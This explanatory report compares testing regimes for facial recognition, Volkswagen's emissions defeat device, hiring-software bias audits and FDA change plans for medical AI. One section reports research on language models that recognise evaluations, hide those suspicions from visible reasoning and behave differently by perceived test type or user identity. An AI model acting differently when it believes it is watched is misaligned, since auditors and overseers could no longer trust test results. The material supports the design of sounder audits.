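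Even this test was easier than real police work. The photographs were mostly sharp and well posed, and the real database is about 100 times larger, which gives each search far more chances of a false match. The zero false positive rates at 0.90 are also uncertain. For example, the volunteers included 60 Black women, and if each counts as one independent trial, zero false positives among them is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%.

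Cognitec released version 5.5 in 2020 and had reached version 5.9 by the time the results came out, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. NIST had recorded improvements in the meantime, so Cognitec's latest ranking applied to software that the police did not have.

The Home Office published the findings in December 2025. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, had learned of the bias only the week before, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully lobbied to use a system they knew was biased, after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects. The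 Home Office has since bought an Idemia algorithm. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, the algorithm found everyone it should have and produced no false positives within a range of thresholds, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*.

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) reuses the 2022 recordings, so it can compare new products with old ones, as NIST does. All five days of recording were bright and sunny, so the tests reveal little about how products perform on a winter evening. In NPL's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), the product matched NEC's 89% recognition rate at a threshold of 55. NPL judged it equitable at that setting because the differences between groups were not statistically significant, but only three volunteers had triggered false alerts,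 too few to reveal anything but a very large difference.

At a threshold of 50, NPL's verdict on whether the system was equitable depended on the size of the watchlist. With 1,800 faces, NPL expected a false alert for about one in 3,700 Black women who walked past, and judged the system equitable. With 18,000 faces, it expected one for about one in 370, worse than the limit of one in 1,000 that police guidance suggests, and judged the system not equitable. A police force could exceed that limit by adding faces to its watchlist without changing the software, so changes to the threshold or watchlist size must trigger a re-test, as well as changes to the software version.

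## Diesel cars whose software recognised the test

The US emissions test for cars is public, including the speed the car must reach at each second, whereas NIST hides its test photographs from developers. From 2008, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised the emissions test and ran the full emissions controls only during it.

### A public driving pattern

The main test, called FTP-75, takes place in a laboratory on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets a car's wheels turn while the car stays in place. The car follows a fixed pattern of speeds, with frequent stops, while instruments measure its exhaust. The pattern lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 17.77 km, according to *How They Did It*, by Contag, Li and colleagues. The Volkswagens were allowed to emit at most 0.043 grams per kilometre of nitrogen oxides (NOx), which contribute to smog and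 asthma attacks.

The fixed pattern makes results comparable, because any laboratory can repeat the test and a difference between two results comes from the cars, not the traffic. But an engine computer already measures speed, time and temperature, so a programmer can make it compare each journey with the published pattern. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) explains that regulators also tested cars that had covered at least 50,000 miles. These later checks had the same weakness because regulators put those cars on rollers too.

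General Motors exploited a predictable test before Volkswagen did. Contag and colleagues recount that laboratories in the early 1990s tested cars with the air conditioning off. General Motors programmed some Cadillacs to burn a richer fuel mixture whenever the air conditioning was on, which fixed a stalling problem but pushed carbon monoxide above the limit. The company had to recall the cars and pay an $11 million fine.

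### Two modes in one program

US law calls such a mechanism a *defeat device*. Volkswagen's normally started each journey in test mode. It compared the distance covered so far with the distance a car would have covered by that point in each of several official tests, and switched to road mode once the journey matched none of them. Staying in test mode on an ordinary road did Volkswagen little harm, but switching to road mode in a laboratory could have exposed the scheme.

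Road mode let Volkswagen avoid some compromises. One type of NOx filter needs regular bursts of extra fuel to clean itself. Volkswagen had to make the soot filter last 120,000 miles, but it would have lasted only 50,000 in normal use, according to a complaint by New York's attorney general that Contag and colleagues cite.

A hash check like Nevada's would have found nothing wrong, because the cars on the road ran exactly the same program as the cars in the laboratory.

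### Three cars on Californian roads

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-governmental organisation, commissioned the study that exposed the difference. It paid West Virginia University about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). The researchers rented two diesel cars and borrowed a third from a private owner, so no manufacturer could prepare them for the study. They put a portable instrument in each car to measure its exhaust gases while they drove set routes in California.

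Thompson and colleagues called the cars A, B and C. The university later confirmed in *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (WVU Today, 2015) that the two with high emissions were Volkswagens. California's air regulator also tested those two in its laboratory. The table compares average NOx emissions with the limit of 0.043 grams per kilometre.

| Test | Car A (Volkswagen) | Car B (Volkswagen) | Car C |
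|---|---|---|---|
| Official laboratory test | 0.022 | 0.016 | – |
| Highway, Los Angeles | 0.614 | 0.344 | 0.048 |
| City, Los Angeles | 0.989 | 0.809 | 0.070 |
| Hills near Los Angeles | 1.505 | 0.671 | 0.409 |
| City, San Diego | 1.480 | 0.675 | – |
| City, San Francisco | – | 0.815 | 0.053 |

Both Volkswagens passed easily in the laboratory and exceeded the limit on every road route, car A by a factor of up to 35. Faulty equipment could not explain this. A scan found no fault codes in any of the cars, and when the researchers ran the portable and laboratory instruments together during a test of car B, the portable one read 0.015 and the laboratory one 0.018. The road runs began with warm engines, which should have made the limit easier to meet. Car C stayed within a factor of two of the limit on three of its four routes, so a diesel car could come close to compliance on ordinary roads.

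The study did not prove cheating. European researchers had already found diesel cars emitting four to seven times the limit on the road, and Thompson and colleagues suggested innocent engineering explanations for car B, such as a catalyst that was too small. A road test can reveal that a car emits more on the road than in the laboratory, but finding the cause takes further investigation.

### The violation notice and the new tests

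The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the California Air Resources Board (CARB) demanded an explanation from Volkswagen. The company admitted to a defeat device on 3 September 2015, according to a letter from CARB (2015). DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that Volkswagen disclosed a second set of engine settings meant to run only during certification tests. On 18 September, 16 months after the university's report, EPA issued a notice of violation covering about 482,000 cars. The cars emitted NOx at up to 40 times the standard, according to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*.

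A week later EPA announced that it would screen for defeat devices. CARB added new screening tests to the standard ones and applied them to Volkswagen's larger, 3.0-litre diesels. Within a few weeks, by 2 November, the regulators had evidence of a defeat device in those cars too, with emissions up to nine times the standard. The larger cars had carried the device since 2009, but the standard test had missed it. The discovery brought the total to about 590,000 cars, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. In 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

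Since September 2017, the European Union has required new models to pass an emissions test on public roads, with portable measuring equipment on board, before they are approved. A working group had begun drafting the rules before the scandal, and its members supplied most of the data for ICCT (2014), which analysed 97 trips by 15 diesel cars. The rules allow NOx emissions on the road to reach a set multiple of the laboratory limit. This multiple was 2.1 at first, so a diesel car with a laboratory limit of 80 milligrams per kilometre could emit 168 on the road. For new models it fell to 1.43 in 2020 and to 1.1 in September 2023.

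The EU also strengthened checks on cars already in use. Independent accredited laboratories may now test them, and since 2020 each member state has had to check at least one vehicle a year for every 40,000 newly registered.

Emissions on the road seem to have fallen. Roadside measurements in European cities have found much less NOx from diesel cars approved under the road test than from slightly older models that had to meet the same laboratory limit. The newer cars had also had less time to wear, so the road test may not explain the whole difference. In the United States, ICCT (2020) still listed undiscovered defeat devices among the problems that more real-world measurements could reveal.

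### Repeatable or unpredictable

Road tests are harder to cheat because nobody can predict exactly how the drive will go, but this also makes them less precise. On the Los Angeles highway route, car A emitted 0.41 grams per kilometre on one run and 0.81 on the other. The second run was during the evening rush hour, and the car was also burning soot out of its filter. Such a test cannot distinguish emissions of 0.04 from 0.05, though it can easily distinguish 0.04 from 0.6. The EU originally let cars emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road. Part of that margin allows for the limited accuracy of portable instruments, and the rest gave manufacturers time to adapt.

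Regulators have several ways to make a test less predictable or to do without one:

| Remedy | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random speed patterns in the laboratory | Temperature and instruments stay under control | The car is still on rollers |
| Road tests with portable equipment | Close to normal driving | Traffic, weather and hills affect the result |
| Unannounced tests of rented or borrowed cars | The maker cannot prepare the car | The tester must find and pay for cars |
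| Roadside measurement of passing traffic | Covers thousands of cars in real use | Captures only a moment of each journey |
| Analysis of the software | Can reveal the mechanism itself | May miss mechanisms of an unfamiliar kind |

Contag and colleagues used their own program to search about 900 versions of Volkswagen's engine software for code that compared the car's driving with official test patterns. It found potential defeat devices in more than 400 versions, taking less than two minutes per version on average. It would not have found the device in the Fiat 500X, which the researchers identified by hand, because that device relied on a timer.

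A fixed test and an unpredictable one work best together. The regulator can use the fixed test to enforce a precise limit and compare models, and the unpredictable one to find out whether the results hold under other conditions. The unpredictable test needs few cars, because every car of the same model and software version has the same defeat device. West Virginia University needed only two Volkswagens, but it had to drive them in varied conditions because they would have passed another run of the official pattern.

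### Language models that recognise an evaluation

Bosch, which made the engine computers, wrote the code for Volkswagen's defeat device, and Volkswagen chose the settings. A language model, however, can learn to behave differently under test without anyone programming it to, which leaves no switch in the code for an inspector to find. The audit result may not hold after release, even if the owner hasn't changed the model since the audit.

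Researchers from the MATS training programme and Apollo Research used 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets to study how well AI models distinguish tests from real use. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports that the best models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, did almost as well as humans, though they tended to mistake real use for a test. Those models are now old. Fortune (2025) reported that this ability to recognise tests, called *evaluation awareness*, may partly explain the test results of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

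In May 2026 Anthropic published a method for translating Claude's internal activity into readable text. The RoboRhythms blog post *Claude Knew It Was Being Tested 26% of the Time* (2026) reports that the translations contained suspicions of a test in 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming tasks, but in fewer than 1% of real conversations. Claude mentioned none of these suspicions in its visible reasoning.

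A model that detects a test does not necessarily behave better in it, and its behaviour may vary with what it thinks is being tested. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026) examined the reasoning of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight Chinese model, on a set of safety test questions. The model was 24 to 46 percentage points more likely to comply with a request when it described the test as measuring its abilities. Sometimes its reasoning described a safety test instead, and a single figure for evaluation awareness would hide the difference between these cases from evaluators.

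### The same task from a different user

A model may also respond to who is testing it. In August 2026 Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, published *User awareness in frontier models*, a study of this effect by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues. They kept the tasks the same and varied only the user's identity, which they supplied through an email address and a short note of the kind that Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code gives the model.

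The study used 280 identities in four equal groups: famous people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. The invented colleagues made it possible to separate the effect of a famous name from that of an employer. With each identity, Claude performed four tasks:

- predicting its own behaviour in ethical dilemmas
- estimating its chance of solving hard problems
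- grading answers
- responding to borderline harmful requests

The average effects were small. Claude gave famous people in AI less confident predictions about its own behaviour than it gave ordinary users (by 1.4 percentage points), lower estimates of success (by 1.5 points) and lower grades (by 0.11 points out of 10). It refused their borderline requests about as often as anyone else's. Some individuals had a much larger effect. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, Claude's confidence was 5 points lower, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat a borderline request as suspicious. Zhong and colleagues then tested 24 models from several developers, and 22 expressed lower confidence to her than to ordinary users.

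These figures may overstate the effect across tasks in general. Zhong and colleagues chose tasks that had shown an effect in a small pilot study and dropped others that had not, including one in which the model judged whether transcripts showed a form of cheating. They also mostly measured answers to fixed questions, not performance in important work.

The effect is becoming harder to notice. In the comparison across models, Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the user's identity in 30% of its reasoning traces, while the latest Claude and GPT models did so in fewer than 3%. An auditor who logs in with a work address may therefore see slightly different behaviour from what the public sees, without any sign of this in the model's reasoning. Testing through ordinary-looking accounts would serve the same purpose as West Virginia University's use of rented cars.

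Researchers disagree about whether observing real use would solve the problem. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026), the Cambridge mathematician Maurice Chiodo argues that auditors cannot rely on test environments alone and must sample a model's behaviour when it does not detect their presence. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce and co-wrote its study, objects that sampling real conversations does not reveal new problems before they happen.

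Steinhardt's objection matters most for rare and serious failures. A random sample of conversations will probably miss them, and if it does include one, the harm may already be done. Auditors can use constructed tests to look for such failures before release, but these tests are a poor guide to how often the failures will occur. Anthropic urges caution about the frequencies from its own audits because its researchers deliberately search for scenarios in which models fail. Auditors therefore also need samples of real use to find out how common dangerous behaviour is and whether the tests missed anything.

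## New York City's yearly bias audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of hiring software, based on records of how the software treated real people. Software cannot behave differently for an auditor who works from such records. The city passed the law in 2021 and began to enforce it on 5 July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), it was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The law prescribes a formula that any auditor can apply, but it lets employers decide whether their software is covered, and few have published an audit.

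### Which employers and tools the law covers

The law covers jobs at an office in the city, including part-time ones, and remote jobs attached to such an office. It applies to hiring and promotion, and to early screening as well as the final choice. Software used only to find people to invite to apply is exempt.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and set out the details in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). A covered tool uses machine learning or a similar technique to produce a *simplified output*, such as a score, a ranking or a recommendation. The employer must also give that output a large role in the decision, in one of three ways:

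- relying on it alone
- giving it more weight than any other criterion
- using it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones

Two employers can therefore use the same software and differ in whether they need an audit, because of weights that applicants cannot see. The law applies to an employer that gives the software's score 40% of the weight and splits the rest equally between an interview and a written test, but not to one that gives the score 30% and the interview 40%.

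The auditor must be independent. Anyone who helped develop, distribute or use the tool is disqualified, as is anyone who works for the employer or the vendor or has a financial interest in either. The audit fee evidently does not count as a financial interest, because the auditor's client is normally the employer or the vendor. Nevada also lets slot machine makers pay the laboratories that test their machines, but it requires the laboratories to be accredited and approves the test methods. DCWP does neither, and according to its guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), auditors need no approval from the city.

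Before using the tool, the employer must publish a summary of the latest audit on its website, including the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group and the results. It must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days in advance. Candidates may ask for a different selection process, but the rule does not require the employer to offer one.

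### How auditors calculate the impact ratio

The central measure is the *impact ratio*, a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If an employer selects 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. A ratio of 1 for every group means equal selection rates, which audit theorists call statistical parity.

Auditors calculate the ratio for sexes, for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations of the two. The combinations can reveal differences that don't appear in the separate figures. Suppose an employer receives 100 applications from each of four groups and selects 60 white men, 40 white women, 40 Black men and 60 Black women. Men and women have the same selection rate, and so do white and Black applicants, so all those ratios are 1. But white women and Black men each have a ratio of 0.67.

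Some tools give scores and leave the employer to choose a cut-off. For these, the auditor finds the median score of all applicants and calculates the share of each group that scored above it, called the *scoring rate*. A group's impact ratio is its scoring rate divided by the highest scoring rate of any group. This ratio can miss differences among the top scores. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio is 1, even if the ten highest scores all belong to men and the employer interviews only those ten.

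Small groups make the ratios unstable. One of DCWP's worked examples has 168 applicants, of whom four are Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men. Three of the four scored above the median, which ties them with Hispanic men for the highest rate, 75%. If the fourth had too, the highest rate would have been 100%, and nearly every other ratio in the table would have dropped by about a quarter.

An auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but this exception doesn't cover the four men, who make up 2.4%. In the published audits that Wright and colleagues examined, a fifth of the ratios were missing for this reason, most of them for Indigenous groups.

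### No pass mark

The law lets an employer keep using a tool whatever its ratios are, and DCWP's guidance confirms that no action is required after a bad result. Other laws against discrimination still apply.

US federal guidance does set a threshold, the *four-fifths rule*. If a group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's, regulators may treat the difference as a sign of discrimination and investigate. The employer can defend the practice by showing, for example, that the criterion is relevant to the job. A ratio above 80% makes an investigation less likely but does not rule one out.

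The women's ratio of 0.75 in the first example falls below the threshold, but it could easily be due to chance. A standard test divides the difference between the two selection rates by its expected random variation, and a result of at least 1.96 counts as statistically significant. The result is 1.5 with 100 men and 100 women, and 4.7 with 1,000 of each and the same selection rates. Software that gave every applicant the same 35% chance of selection would produce a ratio below 0.8 in about a quarter of audits with 100 men and 100 women.

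Federal practice considers both the ratio and its statistical significance, according to *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026). New York's rule requires only the ratio, though readers of an audit can work out the significance from the applicant numbers.

The federal threshold may also be losing force. Bommasani and colleagues note that the president questioned in a 2025 executive order whether employers should be liable for unintended differences between groups. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that federal officials argued in a June 2026 memo that enforcing such liability contradicts Title VII, the main US law against employment discrimination.

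### Pooled data and old versions

An audit may combine records from several employers that use the same tool. An employer can rely on the audit if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool before. DCWP does not require the employers to have hired for the same type of job.

Pooling data from several employers can hide large differences in selection rates. Suppose one employer selects 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, while another selects 30 of 100 men and 60 of 100 women. Each has an impact ratio of 0.5 for the less selected sex. Together they select 90 of 200 men and 90 of 200 women, so the pooled ratio is 1.

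Bommasani and colleagues found a similar effect in 4.2 million real applications to 156 employers. One vendor, pymetrics, had screened them all by scoring how applicants played online games. Across all positions, the software recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. Of the individual positions with enough data, 10.6% had a ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants and a statistically significant difference in recommendation rates. These positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. The vendor had tried to remove bias from each model before using it. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors report results for each position, and they point out that the city's worked example pools several employers.

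Employers may rely on an audit for one year, and DCWP's rule requires a new one only when that year is up, even if the model has changed considerably. A vendor could retrain the model the day after the audit, and its customers could go on using the old result. The published summary must give the date of the audit and the date the employer began using the tool, but it doesn't have to include a version number or hash.

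Using records of past decisions adds a further delay. In one of the rule's examples, an employer supplies three years of data. If the vendor released several versions in that period, the ratio averages over all of them and may be a poor measure of the current one. The selection rates also reflect the choices of any staff who acted on the software's output. To measure the current version alone, an auditor would need to run it on a fixed set of applications, which the law does not require. Cen and Alur note that the rules let auditors decide how to access the algorithm and what evidence to collect.

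### A search of 391 employers' websites

Wright and colleagues tested how much the public could learn through the law. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, most of which had recently hired Cornell graduates or were leading providers of internships. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, looking at its website and its pages on the job sites LinkedIn and Indeed. The researchers checked what the students found and asked the employers to correct any errors.

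They found 18 audits and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had published an audit and 12 had published a notice.

These numbers do not show how many employers broke the law. An employer without an audit or notice on its website may

- use no such software
- not know about the law
- have decided that its software is not covered
- still be looking for an auditor
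- have an audit and be withholding it
- have sent its notice by email or post
- have put the documents where the students did not find them

Some of these are violations and others are lawful, but an outsider cannot tell which. Wright and colleagues call this *null compliance*. Of the 26 employers that completed a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another employer had published an audit with a disclaimer that, in its opinion, the law did not cover its tool.

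Suspiciously few of the published impact ratios, only nine of 386, were below 0.8. Auditors told researchers in a companion study that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several of the auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. One employer had removed an audit with two low ratios from its website before the search began.

Employers have a financial reason to withhold a bad result. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year by Wright and colleagues' estimate. A discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, and a published ratio below 0.8 would help the people suing. Someone with experience at a vendor told the Ada Lovelace Institute, for *Code & conduct* (2024), that "everybody is scared about putting anything out that's below point eight".

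### What the auditors encountered

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, and the US institute Data & Society interviewed auditors and other experts. The auditors found the calculation easy but had trouble getting the data. The vendor often held the hiring records, and one interviewee described having to be aggressive to obtain them. Many employers had never recorded applicants' sex or ethnicity, and some argued that they therefore could not be biased.

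Some auditors guessed missing sex and ethnicity data from names, which DCWP prohibits. One company assumed that half of its candidates were women because about half of the US population is. If an auditor applies that assumption to both the applicants and the people selected, the impact ratio will be exactly 1 whatever the software does. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) also lists data reliability among the main difficulties. Their company, Eticas.ai, built software to carry out these audits.

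The definition of a covered tool also caused problems. An interviewee who knew the law's history told the Ada Lovelace Institute that employers could avoid the law by pointing to a human who "ultimately clicks something". Another, from an audit company, said some clients and prospective clients had decided that the law did not apply to them.

Auditors also disagreed about their role. Some firms only prepared clients for an audit and refused to conduct one, because they thought an auditor should not give advice. Others conducted the audit and also advised clients on improving the results. A third group certified audits done by others. An employer could buy very different levels of scrutiny under the same law, and the published ratios would not show which level it had bought.

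### The state's review of enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, judged the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". DCWP relied mainly on complaints, but when the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, 75% never reached DCWP, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt, whose firm DCI Consulting sells bias audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer in question.

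The Comptroller also repeated DCWP's check of 32 companies that had published audits. DCWP had found one problem, while the Comptroller found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the way companies published the results. Even with the formula, two public bodies judged the same documents differently. Employers that publish nothing are harder to check than these 32.

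DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. Timko and Schmidt report that DCWP accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to route complaints properly, consult the city's technology office and monitor whether employers renew their audits each year. It declined to search for violations beyond the complaints it receives, study why it receives so few, or fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

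The Comptroller concluded that the law allows DCWP to search more actively, but Wright and colleagues write that the law gives DCWP no proactive powers of investigation. Both may be partly right, because DCWP needs no special power to read employers' websites but cannot learn from a website how much weight an employer gives to a score.

DCWP's general approach to enforcement became tougher in 2026. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026), the law firm WilmerHale told its clients to expect more aggressive action under the new commissioner, Sam Levine, who has more money and staff. If he applies this approach to Local Law 144, the promise to monitor yearly renewals will be the easiest to check, because every published audit is dated.

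### A precise formula with a voluntary scope

Because the formula is standardised, two competent auditors with the same records should arrive at the same ratios. Some of the Ada Lovelace Institute's interviewees praised the procedure's simplicity, and some said the law had led companies to adopt better practices in other areas of AI. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated hiring tools for jobs in New York. It is unclear whether this helped applicants, because nobody has to publish impact ratios for human recruiters.

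But accurate ratios can still mislead the public if employers choose which ones to publish, and a more sophisticated formula would not fix this. Suppose 200 employers use covered software, and half of them have a ratio below 0.8. If 20 employers with good results publish an audit and only one with a bad result does, about 95% of the published audits will show a ratio of at least 0.8, even though every calculation is correct.

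Wright and colleagues propose removing most of the employer's discretion. The law would cover any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however much weight the employer gives it, and employers would file their audits in a common public register. A missing audit would then be much stronger evidence of a violation. However, some employers would pay for audits of software that barely affects their decisions.

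They also suggest a minimum impact ratio. The city would have to combine it with a test of statistical significance, because otherwise many small employers with fair software would fail by chance. A minimum would also make publishing bad results riskier for employers, so it would work only if the city could detect missing audits.

Early drafts of the law made vendors responsible for the audits. The final law made employers responsible instead, a change the Ada Lovelace Institute attributes to lobbying, though the city also has less power over vendors based elsewhere. The change also made re-testing harder, because an employer that leases the software may not know when the vendor has changed the model.

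## Medical devices and EU rules that approve later changes in advance

New York lets employers rely on a bias audit for a year, even if the vendor retrains the model the next day. Medical device regulators, by contrast, normally require a maker to go back to them before changing a device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. This slows improvements to software that could get better with every new batch of data, so the United States now lets makers get approval for future changes in advance. The European Union has a similar exemption in its AI law and may add one to its device law.

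### Why medical AI is usually locked

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Most of the roughly 1,450 AI devices that FDA has authorised went through the 510(k) procedure, in which the maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. A significant change normally requires a new 510(k). Makers have therefore generally sold their AI as locked models, as Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) note in *AEGIS*.

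A locked model can still become less accurate, because hospitals buy new scanners, treatments change and different patients arrive. Regulators may not notice the decline, because FDA's database of adverse events collects individual incidents, and a gradual loss of accuracy is not a reportable event.

Hospitals can at least check whether their patients still resemble those in the test. Afdideh and colleagues tried a method for this on intensive-care data from two hospitals. With batches of 500 patients, it flagged every batch from the second hospital and raised no false alarms on batches from the first. The method detects changes in the patients' data but does not measure whether the model now makes more mistakes.

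### The three parts of a US change plan

In 2022 Congress gave FDA the power to approve a *change plan* (FDA's term is "predetermined change control plan"), which describes permitted future changes and the tests each must pass. FDA issued its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025. It replaced a December 2024 edition, FDA (2024), which had the same three parts. The maker submits the plan with the device, and FDA reviews both. The guidance is not binding, but the maker must follow the plan once FDA has authorised it.

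The first part, the *description of modifications*, lists the planned changes. FDA wants a small number of specific changes that the maker can test, such as higher accuracy after retraining, compatibility with more scanners, or an extra input like the patient's age. The maker also states how often it expects to update the device, whether software or people will make the changes, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

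The second part, the *modification protocol*, explains how the maker will develop, test and release each change. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, describe its four components:

- data management, including how the maker keeps test data away from the developers
- retraining, including which parts of the model may change and what triggers it
- performance evaluation, with the measures, statistical methods and pass marks
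- update procedures, including how the maker will inform users, monitor the new version and, if necessary, restore the old one

One of FDA's hypothetical examples is a hospital monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The maker wants to retrain it to reduce false alarms. Under the protocol, the new version passes only if false alarms fall significantly and it still detects nearly as many real emergencies as the original. The protocol sets in advance the largest acceptable drop in detection, which statisticians call the *margin*. A test of whether the drop stays within the margin is called a *non-inferiority test*.

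The third part, the *impact assessment*, sets out the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias, and of all the changes together. Changes that are harmless separately can cause problems in combination. For example, retraining a model on images from one brand of scanner may cause no trouble until another planned change makes the software available on other brands.

FDA will also consider plans for devices that update themselves, and advises makers to limit how far these updates can go. Plans are harder to write for systems that determine their own changes, because the maker must describe each change in advance.

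### Changes that need a new submission

A change must keep the device within its intended use, and the maker must carry it out exactly as the protocol says. FDA's examples, all hypothetical, show where the limits are:

| Device | Allowed under the plan | Needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital monitor | Retraining to reduce false alarms | Claiming to predict instability before it begins |
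| Skin lesion software for clinicians | Use with more smartphones whose cameras meet a set minimum | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard from the one in the plan |
| Software that finds misplaced feeding tubes on X-rays | Higher sensitivity, or use with more X-ray machines | Detecting a collapsed lung |

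Good test results do not bring an unlisted change within the plan. In the feeding tube example, the software detects collapsed lungs as accurately as it detects misplaced tubes, but FDA has not reviewed that use or the method of testing it. In the ventilator example, the change is on the list, but the maker could not follow the agreed method.

Most changes to the plan itself also need a new submission. Otherwise a maker whose new version failed could simply lower the pass mark.

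### The maker tests and FDA reviews the method

FDA reviews the maker's plan for testing future versions, and then the maker runs the tests. If a version passes, the maker records the results in its own quality system and releases the update without sending FDA a new application. By the definitions used for slot machines and hiring software, this is first-party testing, although FDA has approved the criterion and the method.

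Nevada's fast route for online gambling requires a laboratory to certify changes afterwards, but FDA's plans include no such test. If the maker later applies for approval of another change, it should summarise the updates it has already made, but FDA does not intend to review again whether they were adequate.

Two safeguards partly make up for this, though both depend on honest and complete records. A maker that fails a test must record the failure and hold back the change, though it may test again if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. Departing from the plan also generally makes the device "adulterated and misbranded", which allows FDA to seek a seizure or an injunction.

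Users learn about updates mainly from labels, release notes and version histories. A new version or model also needs a new unique device identifier, a code that distinguishes it from earlier ones. A hospital can use this code to see which version it is supposed to have, but the code, unlike a slot machine's hash, does not prove which files are running.

### The Fibresolve update

Fibresolve, made by the US company IMVARIA, analyses chest CT scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. More than 200 other lung diseases can look similar, and doctors sometimes have to remove lung tissue to tell them apart, which carries a risk of death. The FDA authorised the software in 2024, along with a plan for later changes to it.

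*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the first update. Version 1 used only the CT scan. Version 2 adds a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and *forced vital capacity*, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. The software combines the two models' outputs, or uses version 1 if any of the extra information is missing.

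The plan required version 2 to meet the endpoints set for the original device, which were a *sensitivity* (the share of patients with the disease whom it identifies) above 30% and a *specificity* (the share of patients without the disease whom it correctly clears) above 80%. Version 2 also had to be non-inferior to version 1 on both measures, with a margin of 10 percentage points.

The test set was the same 300 patients IMVARIA had used to test version 1. Neither model had been trained on data from these patients. Teams of specialists had established the diagnoses, with tissue samples for almost 95% of the patients. The researchers also reported results for 137 patients with thin-slice scans, the kind Fibresolve is intended for.

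| Measure | Patients | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | All 83 with the disease | 41.0% | 44.6% |
| Specificity | All 217 without it | 86.6% | 88.0% |
| Sensitivity | 40 with the disease, thin-slice scans | 55.0% | 57.5% |
| Specificity | 97 without it, thin-slice scans | 82.5% | 84.5% |

Version 2 passed. The 95% confidence interval for the change in sensitivity ran from a 1.2-point loss to a 9.1-point gain, so a 10-point loss was very unlikely. For specificity, the interval ran from a 0.5-point loss to a 3.7-point gain.

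The evidence that version 2 is better is weak. The two versions gave different answers for only ten of the 300 patients, and the totals imply that version 2 was right for eight of them and version 1 for two. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 11% of the time. In patients whose lungs still worked well, both versions found only 11.8% of cases, so the extra information did not help detect early disease.

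Testing both versions on the same patients is cheap and makes the comparison more precise, because neither version can benefit from easier cases. But IMVARIA already knew how version 1 had performed on these patients. If it reuses them for many future versions, the software could gradually become fitted to the test set. NIST's limit on submissions reduces the same risk. FDA asks makers who plan to reuse test data how they will prevent such fitting.

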